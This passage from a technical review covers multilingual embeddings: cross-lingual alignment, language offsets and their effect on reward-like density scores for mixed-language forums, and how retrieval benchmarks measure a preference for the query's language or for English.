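cᵢᵢ > cᵢⱼ and cᵢᵢ > cⱼᵢ for every j ≠ i

A pair counts only if the two sentences are each other's best match. The score depends on the ranking of the cosine similarities, not their size, so a component that all texts share cannot inflate it. With 100 sentences, about one pair in 200 would count if the similarities were random.

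A vocabulary that fitted the languages better raised the alignment score substantially in the early and middle layers, with a few exceptions. In Chinese, for example, the score fell slightly when the vocabulary narrowed from five languages to two. The English–German models first reached 0.90 at layer 13 with the 419-language vocabulary and at layer 10 with the two-language one. In the later layers, the score was already high with both the 419-language and the five-language vocabularies. To check whether the better vocabularies had simply produced better models, von Rad and colleagues compared models of equal quality, and about three quarters of the effect on alignment remained.

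The better vocabularies did not improve transfer between languages. Von Rad and colleagues found that adding English to a model's training improved predictions in French, made little difference in German and worsened predictions in Arabic and Chinese. The languages ranked in this order with all four vocabularies, and the average benefit with each vocabulary was within half a percentage point of the overall mean.

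For an encoder that takes its vectors from the last layers, these results suggest that fragmentation delays cross-lingual alignment more than it prevents it. A new vocabulary alone would then help less than the correlation of −0.79 suggests. But this conclusion is much safer for German than for Odia. All five languages tested have abundant text, and each two-language model was trained on about 15 billion tokens per language. A model that has seen little of a language may never learn to reassemble its words well, and the experiment could not detect this.

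### English in the middle layers

Some language models seem to use English as a pivot, converting other languages into something close to English before they answer. Kargaran and colleagues built their score on this idea. They cite an experiment by Wendler and colleagues on Llama 2, a model trained mostly on English. The model's middle layers gave English words a higher probability than the equivalent words in the language of the prompt, and the correct words in that language became more probable only in the upper layers.

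If a model works this way, a language should benefit more from the model's abilities the closer its sentences land to their English translations. Kargaran and colleagues tested this with nine models and found an average correlation of 0.90 between a language's alignment score and the model's accuracy in that language on tests of reading, knowledge and reasoning. The score is therefore useful for predicting accuracy in languages that have no tests of their own. The correlation does not establish that better cross-lingual alignment causes better performance, and in the vocabulary experiment alignment rose without any gain in transfer.

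Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, used the internal vectors of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 to match translated sentences across 35 languages. They searched in all 1,190 directions, so English had no special role. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers of both models, but the average stayed below 50%, and low-resource languages reached less than half of that average. Languages are therefore closest together in the middle layers, which is consistent with English acting as a pivot, but also with a shared form that is not English.

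*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) showed that the apparent role of English depends on the measuring tool. One tool passes a vector from a middle layer directly through the model's output stage, as if it came from the final layer, and many of the resulting words are English. Another compares the vector with typical vectors for each language at that layer. By this measure, the same vectors look much less English and more like the language of the prompt.

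The use of English as a pivot also depends on the model. In translation tasks that did not involve English, Llama 2 assigned a relatively high probability to English words. Aya-23, a multilingual model, did so less, and Apertus, a Swiss model trained on many languages, did so least. Bayazit and colleagues had no independent way to tell which tool was right, and their 27 languages include no very low-resource ones. English as a pivot is therefore best understood as a tendency of models trained mainly on English, and its strength is uncertain.

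This tendency matters for embeddings because many recent encoders, including the Qwen3 ones in ALEE, start as language models of this kind. A strong pivot through English could bring a mixed-language forum's posts closer together. It could also weaken distinctions that English lacks, such as *tu* versus *vous*, although none of these studies tested that.

Aziz and colleagues found that safety failures in low-resource languages often occur when a model represents a request as harmful but does not act on that representation. Poor matching with English therefore does not prove that a model lacks the relevant information.

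### Aligned on common words, different elsewhere

Other languages also influence how models represent English. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) examined whether learning a second language changes a model's representation of English. They trained 40 small language models with the same design and tokenizer, some on English alone and others on English and a second language (Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German).

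Two separately trained models can hold the same information in differently oriented spaces, so Mukherjee and colleagues first rotated one space onto the other, using 3,000 common English words as anchors. They then took 1,000 other English concepts and located each one along 50 contrasts, such as red versus white. "Wedding dress", for example, might lie nearer to red in a model that had also learned another language. For each contrast, D is the average difference between a concept's positions in the two models. Models also differ by chance, so the reported quantity is

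ΔD = D(English-only, bilingual) − D(English-only, English-only with another random seed)

ΔD was positive in all 32 comparisons. When both models were trained on the same amount of English, the median ΔD was 0.16 if the English documents were the same and 0.18 if they were not. The differences were largest in the middle layers on average, and the same concept could move towards opposite ends of a contrast depending on the second language. Models that agree on common words can evidently still disagree on the rest of the vocabulary.

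The consequences for acceptance density are probably smaller than these results suggest. Mukherjee and colleagues also compared each concept's 25 nearest neighbours, which is closer to what the density score uses. The excess disagreement averaged 0.015 (SD 0.016) for neighbours, compared with 0.042 (SD 0.038) for the cosines between concepts. Evidently, a concept can shift along a chosen contrast and still keep most of its neighbours.

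The study compares models, not languages, so it does not show that Persian speakers picture wedding dresses differently. None of the eight added languages is low-resource, and each two-language condition had only one random seed. If training a model half in a second language can shift its English concepts, English could plausibly cause much larger shifts in the concepts of a language that makes up a tiny share of the training text. The experiment did not test such a mixture.

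Some of the agreement between languages does not depend on training them together. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) found that rotating the vectors of a model trained on one language could partly recover those of a model trained on another. In every language pair, the match was better than with shuffled sentences. Languages describe much of the same world, which is enough to give their spaces a similar shape. A developer who relies on such a rotation should still test it on words not used to fit it, preferably words the community argues about.

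## Language offsets and their effect on density scores

The embeddings of two languages can form similar shapes in different parts of the same space, separated by a language offset. This offset is the part of an embedding that reflects a text's language, regardless of its content. A constant offset does not harm acceptance density on a forum that uses a single language, but on a forum where most posts are in one of two languages, it can make a good reply in the other language score lower than a poor one in the main language.

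### Content plus an offset

To prove that one space can serve any number of languages, Bafna and colleagues build such a space out of offsets. Each meaning c has a content vector z_c of length one. Each language ℓ has an offset u_ℓ of length r, in dimensions of its own. The embedding of meaning c in language ℓ puts the two side by side and scales the result to length one:

x(c, ℓ) = (z_c, u_ℓ) / √(1 + r²)

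Because content and offset use separate dimensions, their inner products simply add up. The cosine of two embeddings is therefore

cos(x(c, ℓ), x(d, m)) = [ cos(z_c, z_d) + r² cos(u_ℓ, u_m) ] / (1 + r²)

Two texts in the same language have the same offset, so the cosine between their offsets is 1. Every similarity within a language is then (cos(z_c, z_d) + r²)/(1 + r²), which preserves the order of the content similarities.

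Two translations have the same content, so for them it is the first cosine that is 1. A translation's most dangerous rival is a text in the original language that means almost the same thing, because it has the advantage of a shared offset. If different meanings always have a content cosine below γ, the translation stays ahead of every rival as long as

cos(u_ℓ, u_m) > 1 − (1 − γ)/r²

Strong cross-lingual alignment requires the distance between two languages to be smaller than the smallest distance between two meanings. Suppose r = 1 and γ = 0.9. An English near-synonym of "dog" can then have a cosine of almost (0.9 + 1)/2 = 0.95 with it. If the English and German offsets have a cosine of 0.95, *Hund* has a cosine of 0.975 with "dog" and is closer to it than the near-synonym is. If the offsets have a cosine of 0.8, the cosine between *Hund* and "dog" drops to 0.90, and the near-synonym can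 be closer. *Hund* is still the nearest German word because all German words have the same offset, so an offset of this kind can break strong alignment but not weak alignment.

### Room for 7,000 languages

The offsets have to be close together to meet this condition, but they can't coincide, because Bafna and colleagues also require all embeddings to be distinguishable. Without that requirement, every translation could occupy the same point, and extra languages would need no extra dimensions. The proof gives the number of dimensions that L offsets need to be both close and distinct.

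To show that a multiple of log L dimensions is enough, we treat the offsets as points on a sphere and choose a round patch small enough that any two points in it are close enough to meet the condition. We add points to the patch, each at least some minimum angle from all the others, until no more fit. Every spot in the patch is then within the minimum angle of some point, since otherwise another point would fit. Small patches centered on the points, with the minimum angle as their radius, therefore cover the large patch, so the number of points is at least the large patch's area divided by a small patch's area. This ratio grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For offsets with cosines between 0.9 and 0.99, each extra dimension multiplies it by nearly 1.6.

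The other half of the proof shows that a space with far fewer dimensions would not be enough. The L translations of a single meaning must all be some minimum angle apart, so patches with a radius of half that angle around each translation cannot overlap, and their total area cannot exceed that of the sphere. The number of such patches that fit on a sphere grows at most exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the number of dimensions must grow at least in proportion to log L.

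To fit 7,000 languages into 30 extra dimensions, Bafna and colleagues give every offset the same component along one dimension, which makes up 94.5% of its squared length, and point the remainder in a random direction in the other 29. The cosine of two offsets is then 0.945 + 0.055t, where t is the cosine of their random parts. This is between 0.9 and 0.99 unless t is below −9/11 or above 9/11, and the probability of that is about 3.3 in 100 million. There are about 24.5 million pairs of languages, so the probability that any pair falls outside the range is at most 0.82. Because this is less than 1, at least one arrangement must keep every pair within the range.

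Thirty dimensions are few for encoders that have hundreds or thousands. But the theorem concerns where the vectors could lie, and a network of a given size might still be unable to learn to put them there.

### What training does with the room

Bafna and colleagues also trained small, four-layer encoders to predict missing words in up to 100 languages, adding languages in order of how much text they have. They compared each text's 20 nearest neighbours with those in the English space of e5-large-v2. They also measured how often a text's nearest neighbour in a different language was its translation, and how well the encoder predicted missing words.

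The total amount of training text either stayed at 500 million tokens or grew with the number of languages, and the languages had either equal or realistic shares of it. Bafna and colleagues averaged the results over either the original ten languages or all of them, which makes eight settings. In four of these, every measure got worse as the number of languages grew:

| Total text | Shares | Original ten languages | All languages |
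|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Equal | All measures worse | All measures worse |
| Fixed | Realistic | Some held up | All measures worse |
| Growing | Equal | Some held up | Some held up |
| Growing | Realistic | Some held up | All measures worse |

The pattern mostly follows how much text the evaluated languages have. With a fixed total split equally, going from 10 languages to 100 reduces each language's text from 50 million tokens to 5 million. When every language kept its 50 million, the measures stayed stable or improved. In the bottom row, which is closest to how developers usually add languages, the average over all languages falls because each new language brings less text than the ones before it, while the scores for the original ten stay roughly the same. This suggests that a shortage of its own text affects a small language more than competition for space does.

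These results support the view that data and training cause the distortions, rather than a lack of dimensions. The trained encoders also used their dimensions inefficiently. In the one setting where the average over all languages held up, the differences between translations grew to occupy as much as half of the available dimensions. In all the settings, the directions that separated languages overlapped considerably with those that separated meanings, whereas the construction keeps them apart. Bafna and colleagues describe these checks as preliminary, and larger encoders may behave differently.

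Further training can make the offset much smaller. *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025) plots English and Japanese sentences from mGTE, a multilingual encoder, and finds that the embeddings in its last layer are largely independent of language. Earlier studies had found that networks trained only to fill in missing words place each language in a separate region, even in their upper layers. The paper suggests that mGTE's additional training on sentence tasks explains the difference, though its evidence is a two-dimensional plot of two well-resourced languages.

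Without such training, the offset can be almost as large as a difference in meaning. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Steering beyond Language*, prompted the language model Llama-2-7B to condense each sentence into one word and used the resulting vector as the embedding. They then compared translated sentences in 18 languages. In 36.2% of comparisons, a sentence was closer to an unrelated one in its own language than to its translation. The average cosine distance to a translation was 85.6% of the distance to an unrelated sentence. Bafna and colleagues' condition requires it to be smaller than the distance between the two most similar meanings, so this model misses by a wide margin. (Some of the distance may be a failure to recognise the same meaning, not an offset.)

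Dedicated encoders differ greatly in how much their language offsets harm search. In *SHIFT*, Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026) estimated each language's offset as the average difference between the embeddings of passages and their translations. Subtracting it raised the score for search in a mixed-language collection from 0.633 to 0.737 for multilingual-e5-large, where 1 is a perfect ranking, but only from 0.715 to 0.717 for BGE-M3. Developers therefore cannot assume that every multilingual encoder has a harmful offset.

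### Communities that use one language

On a forum that uses a single language, every text has the same offset, so the offset cancels. The squared distance d² between two content vectors shrinks to d²/(1 + r²), and the squared median bandwidth shrinks by the same factor, so every preference pair stays the same. If acceptance density works badly for a Hausa-only forum, the cause must be errors in the encoder's distances between the contents of Hausa texts, not a constant offset.

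An experiment on encoders that match captions with images gives similar evidence. In *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?*, Han, Moon and colleagues (2026) identified a caption's language from its embedding more than 99% of the time. They then erased the directions that made this possible, reducing identification to about chance, and measured how often an image's top-ranked caption was the right one. For five lower-resource languages, including Swahili and Bengali, the average fell only from 44.1% to 43.0% in one encoder, MetaCLIP-2, and from 21.7% to 21.6% in another, SigLIP-2. Erasing random directions had about the same effect. Han and colleagues scored each language separately, so one would expect these results if the offset is roughly constant.

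Intervening inside the network made a much larger difference. Three layers before MetaCLIP-2's final projection, Han and colleagues replaced the internal vector that summarises a Swahili caption with the one from the caption's English version. Accuracy rose from 22.1% to 69.1%. Vectors from unrelated English captions reduced the average for the five languages to 7.7%, so the benefit depended on the content of the English caption, not just its language. Han and colleagues do not claim to know why the vectors for these languages drift away from the English ones during training. Matching captions with images is also a different task from comparing replies.

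### A forum with a 90 to 10 split

When two languages share a forum, the offset no longer cancels. The following example uses hypothetical distances and does not come from Bafna and colleagues or Gerard and Volkova. Suppose 90% of the accepted replies in a neighbourhood are in language A and 10% in language B. The squared distance between two suitable replies is 0.4 if they are in the same language and 1.2 if they are not, so the offset adds 0.8. For unit vectors, these squared distances correspond to cosines of 0.8 and 0.4.

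The offset does not widen the median bandwidth. Of all pairs of accepted replies, 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% are in the same language, so the median squared distance remains 0.4 and 2σ² is 0.8. *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* (Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa, 2017) explains why this happens in general. In a mixture of two groups, at least half of the pairs fall within a group, so when the groups are well separated, the distances within them determine the median.

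A kernel term is exp(−0.4/0.8) = 0.6065 within a language and exp(−1.2/0.8) = 0.2231 across languages. Two candidates that fit equally well, one in each language, therefore score

A: 0.9 × 0.6065 + 0.1 × 0.2231 = 0.568

B: 0.1 × 0.6065 + 0.9 × 0.2231 = 0.261

The A reply scores more than twice as much as the B reply although it is no better. To see how much worse it could be and still win, let x be its squared distance from the accepted replies in A. Its distance from those in B is x + 0.8, so its score is

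exp(−x/0.8) × (0.9 + 0.1 × exp(−0.8/0.8)) = 0.9368 × exp(−x/0.8)

This equals 0.261 when x is about 1.02, so the A reply's cosine with the accepted replies in its own language can fall from 0.80 to about 0.49 before the reply scores lower than a B reply that fits as well as the accepted ones do. Between those two values, the preference pair trains the language model to favour the worse reply.

The break-even distance depends on the size of the offset:

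| Squared distance added by the offset | Score in A | Score in B | Break-even distance for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.593 | 0.486 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 0.583 | 0.392 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.568 | 0.261 | 1.02 |

An addition of 0.8 is large but plausible. If unrelated texts in one language are a squared distance of 1.0 apart, it is 80% of that distance, slightly less than the 85.6% that Lin and colleagues measured in Llama-2-7B. A well-trained encoder should be nearer the top of the table.

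The exact definition of the bandwidth matters less. The calculation sets the squared bandwidth to the median squared distance, as does *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015), while Garreau and colleagues use half that value. Using half would lower both scores but only move the break-even distance from 1.02 to 0.97.

The offset harms B only because B is outnumbered. If the neighbourhood were split equally, both candidates would score 0.415. When a developer compares only B candidates for a prompt, the offset multiplies each score by the same factor (0.43), so it doesn't change their order. In that case it even helps the minority slightly, because it discounts the replies in A. The accepted replies in B are 10% of the neighbourhood but carry 23% of the weight in scoring a B candidate.

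The calculation simplifies by treating all suitable replies as equally far apart, assigning every post to one language, and assuming that members don't care which language a reply is in. It also gives each language a single offset, separate from content. But offsets can vary between texts in the same language, and they overlapped with content in Bafna and colleagues' trained encoders. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* tested 70 strings that could be either Portuguese or Spanish, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). In most layers of Llama 3.2 1B, these strings fell between the two languages' clusters.

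The least realistic assumption is probably that the neighbourhood is 90% A regardless of the question's language, since the same encoder also determines the neighbours.

### When a minority has fewer than 150 threads

If the offset affects the choice of neighbours, a question mostly retrieves threads in its own language. A B reply is then at an even greater disadvantage when the question is in A (0.223 against 0.607), but it has the advantage when the question is in B. That advantage would protect the minority if it had enough threads. If 10% of a forum's threads are in B and one thread in 20 concerns the question's topic, the forum would need 30,000 threads before B had 150 on that topic.

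When there are fewer, the rest of the 150 places go to threads in B on other topics or to threads in A, depending on the size of the offset. A search can return mostly passages in the query's language, even when they are off topic. *LANGSAE EDITING* reports a search with multilingual-e5-large in a pool of 488 passages, each in ten languages, so every query had ten correct results. For Chinese queries, the top 20 contained on average 17.0 irrelevant passages in Chinese, 0.4 irrelevant passages in the other nine languages and about 2.6 correct ones. Chinese was among the worst cases, and English queries found about seven of the ten correct results.

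Another hypothetical example shows how such a neighbourhood affects the scores. B has 50 threads, five of them on the question's topic, with one accepted reply each. Texts in the same language but on different topics are a squared distance of 1.0 apart, and the other distances are as before. An off-topic thread in B, at 1.0, is nearer to the question than an on-topic thread in A, at 1.2. The neighbourhood therefore consists of all 50 threads in B and 100 on-topic threads in A.

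Compare two candidates in B. One addresses the question and is 0.4 from the on-topic replies in B, 1.0 from the off-topic ones and 1.2 from the replies in A. The other is a vague message of encouragement that would suit almost any thread, 0.6 from every reply in B and 1.4 from every reply in A. With 2σ² still at 0.8, they score

specific: (5 × 0.607 + 45 × 0.287 + 100 × 0.223)/150 = 0.255

vague: (50 × 0.472 + 100 × 0.174)/150 = 0.273

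The vague reply wins, but the specific reply would have won by 0.607 to 0.472 if B had 150 on-topic threads. Comparing candidates only within a language would not prevent this error, because both candidates are in B.

A smaller k would exclude the irrelevant threads, and in Gerard and Volkova's tests, accuracy stayed within a few percentage points of its best over a wide range of k. But those tests used English forums with at least 2,706 training pairs each, so they are weak evidence about a minority with five relevant threads.

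Researchers in outlier detection, the search for points that don't fit the rest of the data, have found the same problem with minorities. *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) explains that when distance tracks group membership, the neighbourhoods of people in a small group fill up with people from the majority, which makes those in the small group look like outliers. In *FairOD* (2020), a minority's outlier scores rise as the groups become more unequal in size.

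An outlier detector can flag too many or too few points from a smaller group, depending on how it measures density. In *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) simulated two groups of 1,000 points and removed up to 80% of one of them. Isolation forest, which flags points that are easy to separate from the rest, flagged too many points from the smaller group. Local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, flagged too few.

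Acceptance density doesn't compare a reply's density with that of its neighbours, so replies in a sparse group score low. A developer could divide each score by the typical density of the reply's neighbours, which should help the minority. However, Ding and colleagues show in a mathematical analysis of clustered outliers that local outlier factor, which makes a similar adjustment, tends to miss outliers in the sparser group. The adjusted score could likewise let through bad replies in the minority's language.

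## What cross-lingual retrieval tests measure and find

Most measurements of how language offsets affect real encoders come from search tests. A retriever embeds a query and a pool of documents, then ranks the documents by their closeness to the query. Acceptance density similarly picks the 150 stored contexts nearest to a new one, so search results are useful evidence about that step. However, a retriever can strongly favour the query's language and still score well, which makes the results easy to misread.

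### Three set-ups and two scores

In translation matching, the simplest set-up, the query is a sentence and the pool holds sentences in one other language, including the query's translation. The Tatoeba test, on which zeroing outlier coordinates improved XLM-R, works this way. Every candidate is in the same language, so a constant language offset cannot change which one ranks first. A high score is therefore evidence of weak cross-lingual alignment but not of strong alignment.

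In cross-lingual retrieval, the target is a document that answers the query rather than a translation of it, such as an Arabic law for an English question. If all the documents in the pool are Arabic, the offset again makes no difference. Multilingual retrieval uses a single pool of documents in many languages, like the posts on a mixed-language forum. A relevant Arabic document then has to outrank irrelevant English ones, which requires something close to strong alignment.

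Researchers usually report two scores. Recall@k is the share of a query's relevant documents that appear in the first k results. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) also rewards a retriever for putting them near the top:

DCG@k = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1), summed over ranks i = 1 to k

nDCG@k = DCG@k / (the highest DCG@k that any ordering could reach)

Here gᵢ is 1 if the document at rank i is relevant and 0 if it is not. A relevant document therefore counts for 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.39 in fifth. Neither score takes a document's language into account.

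### Ten documents in two languages

Suppose a pool has six English documents, four of them relevant to a question, and four Hausa documents, one of them relevant. A retriever orders the documents perfectly within each language, but it ranks everything in the query's language above everything in the other. It gives these results when someone asks the question in English and in Hausa:

| Rank | English query | Hausa query |
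|---|---|---|
| 1 | English, relevant | Hausa, relevant |
| 2 | English, relevant | Hausa, irrelevant |
| 3 | English, relevant | Hausa, irrelevant |
| 4 | English, relevant | Hausa, irrelevant |
| 5 | English, irrelevant | English, relevant |
| 6 | English, irrelevant | English, relevant |
| 7 | Hausa, relevant | English, relevant |
| 8 | Hausa, irrelevant | English, relevant |
| 9 | Hausa, irrelevant | English, irrelevant |
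| 10 | Hausa, irrelevant | English, irrelevant |

For the English query, Recall@5 is 4/5 = 0.80 and nDCG@5 is 2.56/2.95 = 0.87. Both scores are high even though two irrelevant English documents outrank the relevant Hausa one. For the Hausa query, the same behaviour gives a Recall@5 of 0.40 and an nDCG@5 of 0.47. The preference is equally strong in both cases, but it does little harm to the English speaker's results because most of the relevant documents are in English, so it would hardly show up in a benchmark with only English queries.

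### Measuring the preference itself

The retriever in the example has a same-language preference, meaning that it ranks texts in the query's language above equally relevant texts in others. Jang and colleagues, whose *SHIFT* estimated language offsets from translations, proposed Target-Languages Recall@k (TLR@k) to expose it. This is recall calculated only over R′, the relevant documents that are not in the query's language:

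TLR@k = the average over queries of |top k ∩ R′| / |R′|

In the example, TLR@5 is 0 for the English query and 1/4 for the Hausa one. Jang and colleagues applied TLR to European Parliament debates, with English debate titles as queries and speeches in six languages as documents. Multilingual-e5-large had a Recall@20 of 0.302 but a TLR@20 of only 0.095.

The query's language also affects the score. On MLQA, a question-answering test in seven languages, the same encoder's TLR@20 was 0.38 for English queries and 0.06 for Chinese ones, while BGE-M3 scored 0.64 for both.

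A low TLR@k could also mean that the encoder is bad at matching texts across languages. Counting the irrelevant results in each language gives more direct evidence of a language preference, since relevance cannot explain why those texts rank highly. *LANGSAE EDITING* removes the correct passages from the top 20 and sorts the rest by language. For Chinese queries, nearly all the irrelevant results were in Chinese.

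MultiLingualRankShift (MLRS) measures how far documents climb after translation. Park and Lee introduced it in 2025, and Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion*, set out the steps. The retriever ranks the documents, a translation system turns those in other languages into the query's language, and the retriever ranks them again. The score for a query is

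MLRS = 100 × Σ max(r_before − r_after, 0) / Σ (r_before − 1)

where r is a translated document's rank and the denominator is the gain if each one rose to first place. A high score means that the retriever ranks the same content higher when it is in the query's language.

Suppose translation puts the relevant documents first in the ten-document example and moves no irrelevant document up. For the English query, the relevant Hausa document moves up from seventh to fifth, a gain of 2 out of a possible 30, and MLRS is 7. For the Hausa query, the four relevant English documents move up three places each, a gain of 12 out of a possible 39, and MLRS is 31. The scores differ even though the preference is the same, because MLRS also depends on which language the relevant documents are in.

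A cleaner comparison is possible when every correct passage exists in several translations. Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *MLAIRE*, define the Language Preference Rate as the share of queries for which the version in the query's language scores higher than all its translations. They tested 33 retrievers, including these six (all figures in per cent):

| Retriever | nDCG, XQuAD (12 languages) | Preference rate, XQuAD | nDCG, Belebele (122 languages) | Preference rate, Belebele |
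|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-nemotron-embed-1b-v2 | 94.6 | 84.1 | 39.0 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 92.4 | 76.5 | 74.4 | 73.2 |
| BGE-M3 | 88.1 | 64.4 | 59.4 | 39.3 |
| multilingual-e5-large | 69.9 | 99.9 | 42.4 | 62.8 |
| LaBSE | 64.7 | 24.0 | 42.2 | 9.0 |
| BM25 (word matching) | 23.3 | 98.8 | 7.3 | 89.8 |

A retriever that ignored language would have a rate of about 8% with 12 languages and 1% with 122, so even LaBSE has some preference for the query's language. But a high rate need not do much harm. Qwen3-Embedding-8B usually ranks the version in the query's language first, but its high nDCG on XQuAD means the translations tend to follow soon after. Multilingual-e5-large has a rate of almost 100% and a much lower nDCG, which suggests irrelevant texts often rank between the versions. Across all 33 retrievers, the rate and nDCG correlate negatively, at −0.32 to −0.42 depending on the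 dataset.

*MLAIRE* also argues that some preference for the query's language is useful, because people want results they can read and check. In one experiment, a language model received the correct passage either in English or in the language of the question. For non-English questions, the model was more accurate and more often answered in the question's language when the passage was also in that language.

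### Multilingual E5 and word matching

BM25, the standard word-matching method, favors documents in the query's language because it scores a document by the query words it contains, and documents in other languages seldom contain them. Encoders are supposed to compare meanings instead, and some show less of this bias. *Language Bias in Information Retrieval* (2025) searched one multilingual collection with equivalent queries in 24 European languages and found more language bias in BM25 than in mDPR, a neural retriever.

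Multilingual E5 is close to BM25 in this respect. Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit (2025), in *What Drives Cross-Lingual Ranking?*, compared five multilingual encoders on three datasets. CLIRMatrix matches Wikipedia titles with articles in eight languages, mMARCO matches web-search questions with passages in 14, and the Large-Scale dataset matches the first sentences of English Wikipedia articles with articles in other languages. The retrievers searched the full multilingual pool each time. The table gives Recall@100, in this case the percentage of queries for which the correct document was among the first 100 results:

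| Encoder | CLIRMatrix | mMARCO | Large-Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomic (nomic-embed-text-v2-moe) | 82.6 | 88.6 | 98.3 |
| multilingual E5 | 48.3 | 77.5 | 93.8 |
| LaBSE | 21.4 | 65.2 | 93.5 |
| mmBERT | 6.0 | 12.1 | 30.3 |
| XLM-R | 1.0 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

Multilingual E5 was the second-best retriever on all three datasets, but it favored documents in the query's language almost as strongly as BM25 did. Nomic, the best retriever, spread its results across languages much more evenly, so good retrieval does not require a strong same-language preference.

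The preference rates in *MLAIRE* support the comparison with BM25 for larger languages, where multilingual-e5-large has a rate of 96% against BM25's 94% on MLQA, and 99.9% against 98.8% on XQuAD. On Belebele, which covers 122 languages, multilingual-e5-large falls to 63% while BM25 stays at 90%. The encoder may represent some small languages so poorly that it places a query closer to the passage's version in a larger, related language than to the version in the query's own language. If so, the weaker preference does not benefit speakers of those small languages.

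Goworek and colleagues also tested retrieval with all the documents in English, which removes the competition between languages. They describe the effect as small or inconsistent, but for multilingual E5 it was large. Its recall rose from 77.5% to 94.7% on mMARCO and fell from 48.3% to 19.5% on CLIRMatrix. The rise would be expected if documents in the query's language had been crowding out the correct ones. However, mMARCO's English passages are the originals from which the others were machine-translated, so cleaner text may account for part of it. CLIRMatrix's English documents were machine translations, and errors in them may have contributed to the fall.

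### Arabic and English documents in one collection

Most benchmarks use Wikipedia and web texts, which resemble what encoders saw in training. In *The Cross-Lingual Cost*, Amiraz, Fyodorov and colleagues (2025) built two tests from more specialised material to represent the collections a company might search. One uses 390 laws of the United Arab Emirates, and the other uses travel advice from the country's foreign ministry. Every document exists in both Arabic and English. The researchers randomly kept only one language version of each document and had a program write questions in a randomly chosen language, so a question's language gave no clue to the language of its answer.

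They counted a search as successful if one of the first 20 passages contained the answer, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Question → document | BGE-M3, laws | BGE-M3, travel | multilingual-e5-large, laws | multilingual-e5-large, travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic → Arabic | 92 | 93 | 88 | 90 |
| English → English | 86 | 93 | 88 | 95 |
| Arabic → English | 89 | 91 | 51 | 55 |
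| English → Arabic | 56 | 79 | 41 | 64 |

With multilingual-e5-large, success falls from about 90% to between 41% and 64% when the question and answer are in different languages. With BGE-M3, it falls only when the question is in English and the answer is in Arabic. A preference for the question's language combined with a preference for English would produce BGE-M3's pattern, because both favor English text when the question is in English but they conflict when it is in Arabic.

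The losses also reduced the accuracy of the answers that a language model wrote from the retrieved passages. With multilingual-e5-large, 68% of answers about the laws were correct when the languages matched, compared with 30% when they did not.

Amiraz and colleagues then restricted each search to the language of the correct document. Success became nearly the same for all four language combinations. The encoders could therefore match an English question with the right Arabic law when the pool held only Arabic laws, but not when it also held English ones. This is direct evidence of weak alignment without strong alignment in a realistic collection.

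In real use, the language of the answer isn't known in advance, but a system can retrieve ten passages from each language. This raised overall success by about 20% for multilingual-e5-large and 3 to 5% for BGE-M3. Equal quotas are harder to justify when a collection has more than two languages or very unequal amounts of text in each, according to Amiraz and colleagues, and both conditions are common on forums.

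### Is English favoured, or just more useful?

If English documents dominate the results, the retriever may be biased towards English, or the English documents may be better. Researchers studying answer systems have struggled to separate these explanations.

Many search systems add a reranker, a second model that reads the query together with each candidate and reorders the list. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2026) examined rerankers with about 2,700 questions in 13 languages. BGE-M3 retrieved 50 Wikipedia passages for each question, and a reranker chose the top five. With the BGE reranker, most of the chosen passages were in English or the question's language. The paper gives the share as "more than 70%" in one place and "around 60%" in another.

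To test whether the reranker was discarding useful passages, Wang and colleagues grouped the 50 candidates by language, generated an answer from the best five in each language and kept the highest-scoring answer. With Llama-3.1-8B writing the answers, the average score rose from 48.9 to 63.6. They conclude that language bias in reranking is a primary bottleneck. The increase overstates the effect of this bias, because the comparison allows up to 13 attempts and uses the correct answer to pick the best one. This would raise the score even if the reranker had no language bias.

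In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026) tested whether a document's language affects how often language models cite it. They took 792 statements with verified sources, kept the questions and the other documents in English, and translated only the document that the model should cite. Llama-3.3-70B chose the correct document 85.9% of the time when it was in English, 77.4% when it was in French and 67.3% when it was in Swahili. Poor comprehension might explain these differences even though the content was the same, since a model that reads Swahili badly will miss a Swahili source even if it has no preference for English.

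*MultiInpaintCOCO* (Manea, Libovický and Rösch, 2026) measures weakness in a language separately from preference for English. Its benchmark contains 953 pairs of photographs that differ in one detail, such as an elephant in place of a giraffe, with captions in 14 languages. The 12 models tested first matched pictures and captions within one language, which measures ability in that language. They then had to choose between a correct caption in one language and an incorrect caption in another for a single picture. For each language, Manea and colleagues counted how many times a model chose an incorrect English caption over a correct one in that language, and subtracted the number of opposite errors. If a model's errors did not depend on language, the difference would be close to zero.

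Averaged over the models and the 13 other languages, errors in favour of English outnumbered errors in favour of the other language by 9 per 100 photograph pairs. The difference ranged from 5 for Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Vietnamese to 24 for Azerbaijani, the language with the least web text.

The Azerbaijani figure probably mixes the two problems. If a model barely understands the correct Azerbaijani caption, an English caption with one wrong word may well look like the better match. Comparing individual models gives better evidence that preference and weakness are distinct:

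- Gemma 3 got 61.0% of the items fully right in Russian and 56.9% in English, yet it had the strongest preference for English of all the models.
- Qwen 3 VL got 50.4% right in Azerbaijani and 72.3% in English, yet it had almost no preference.

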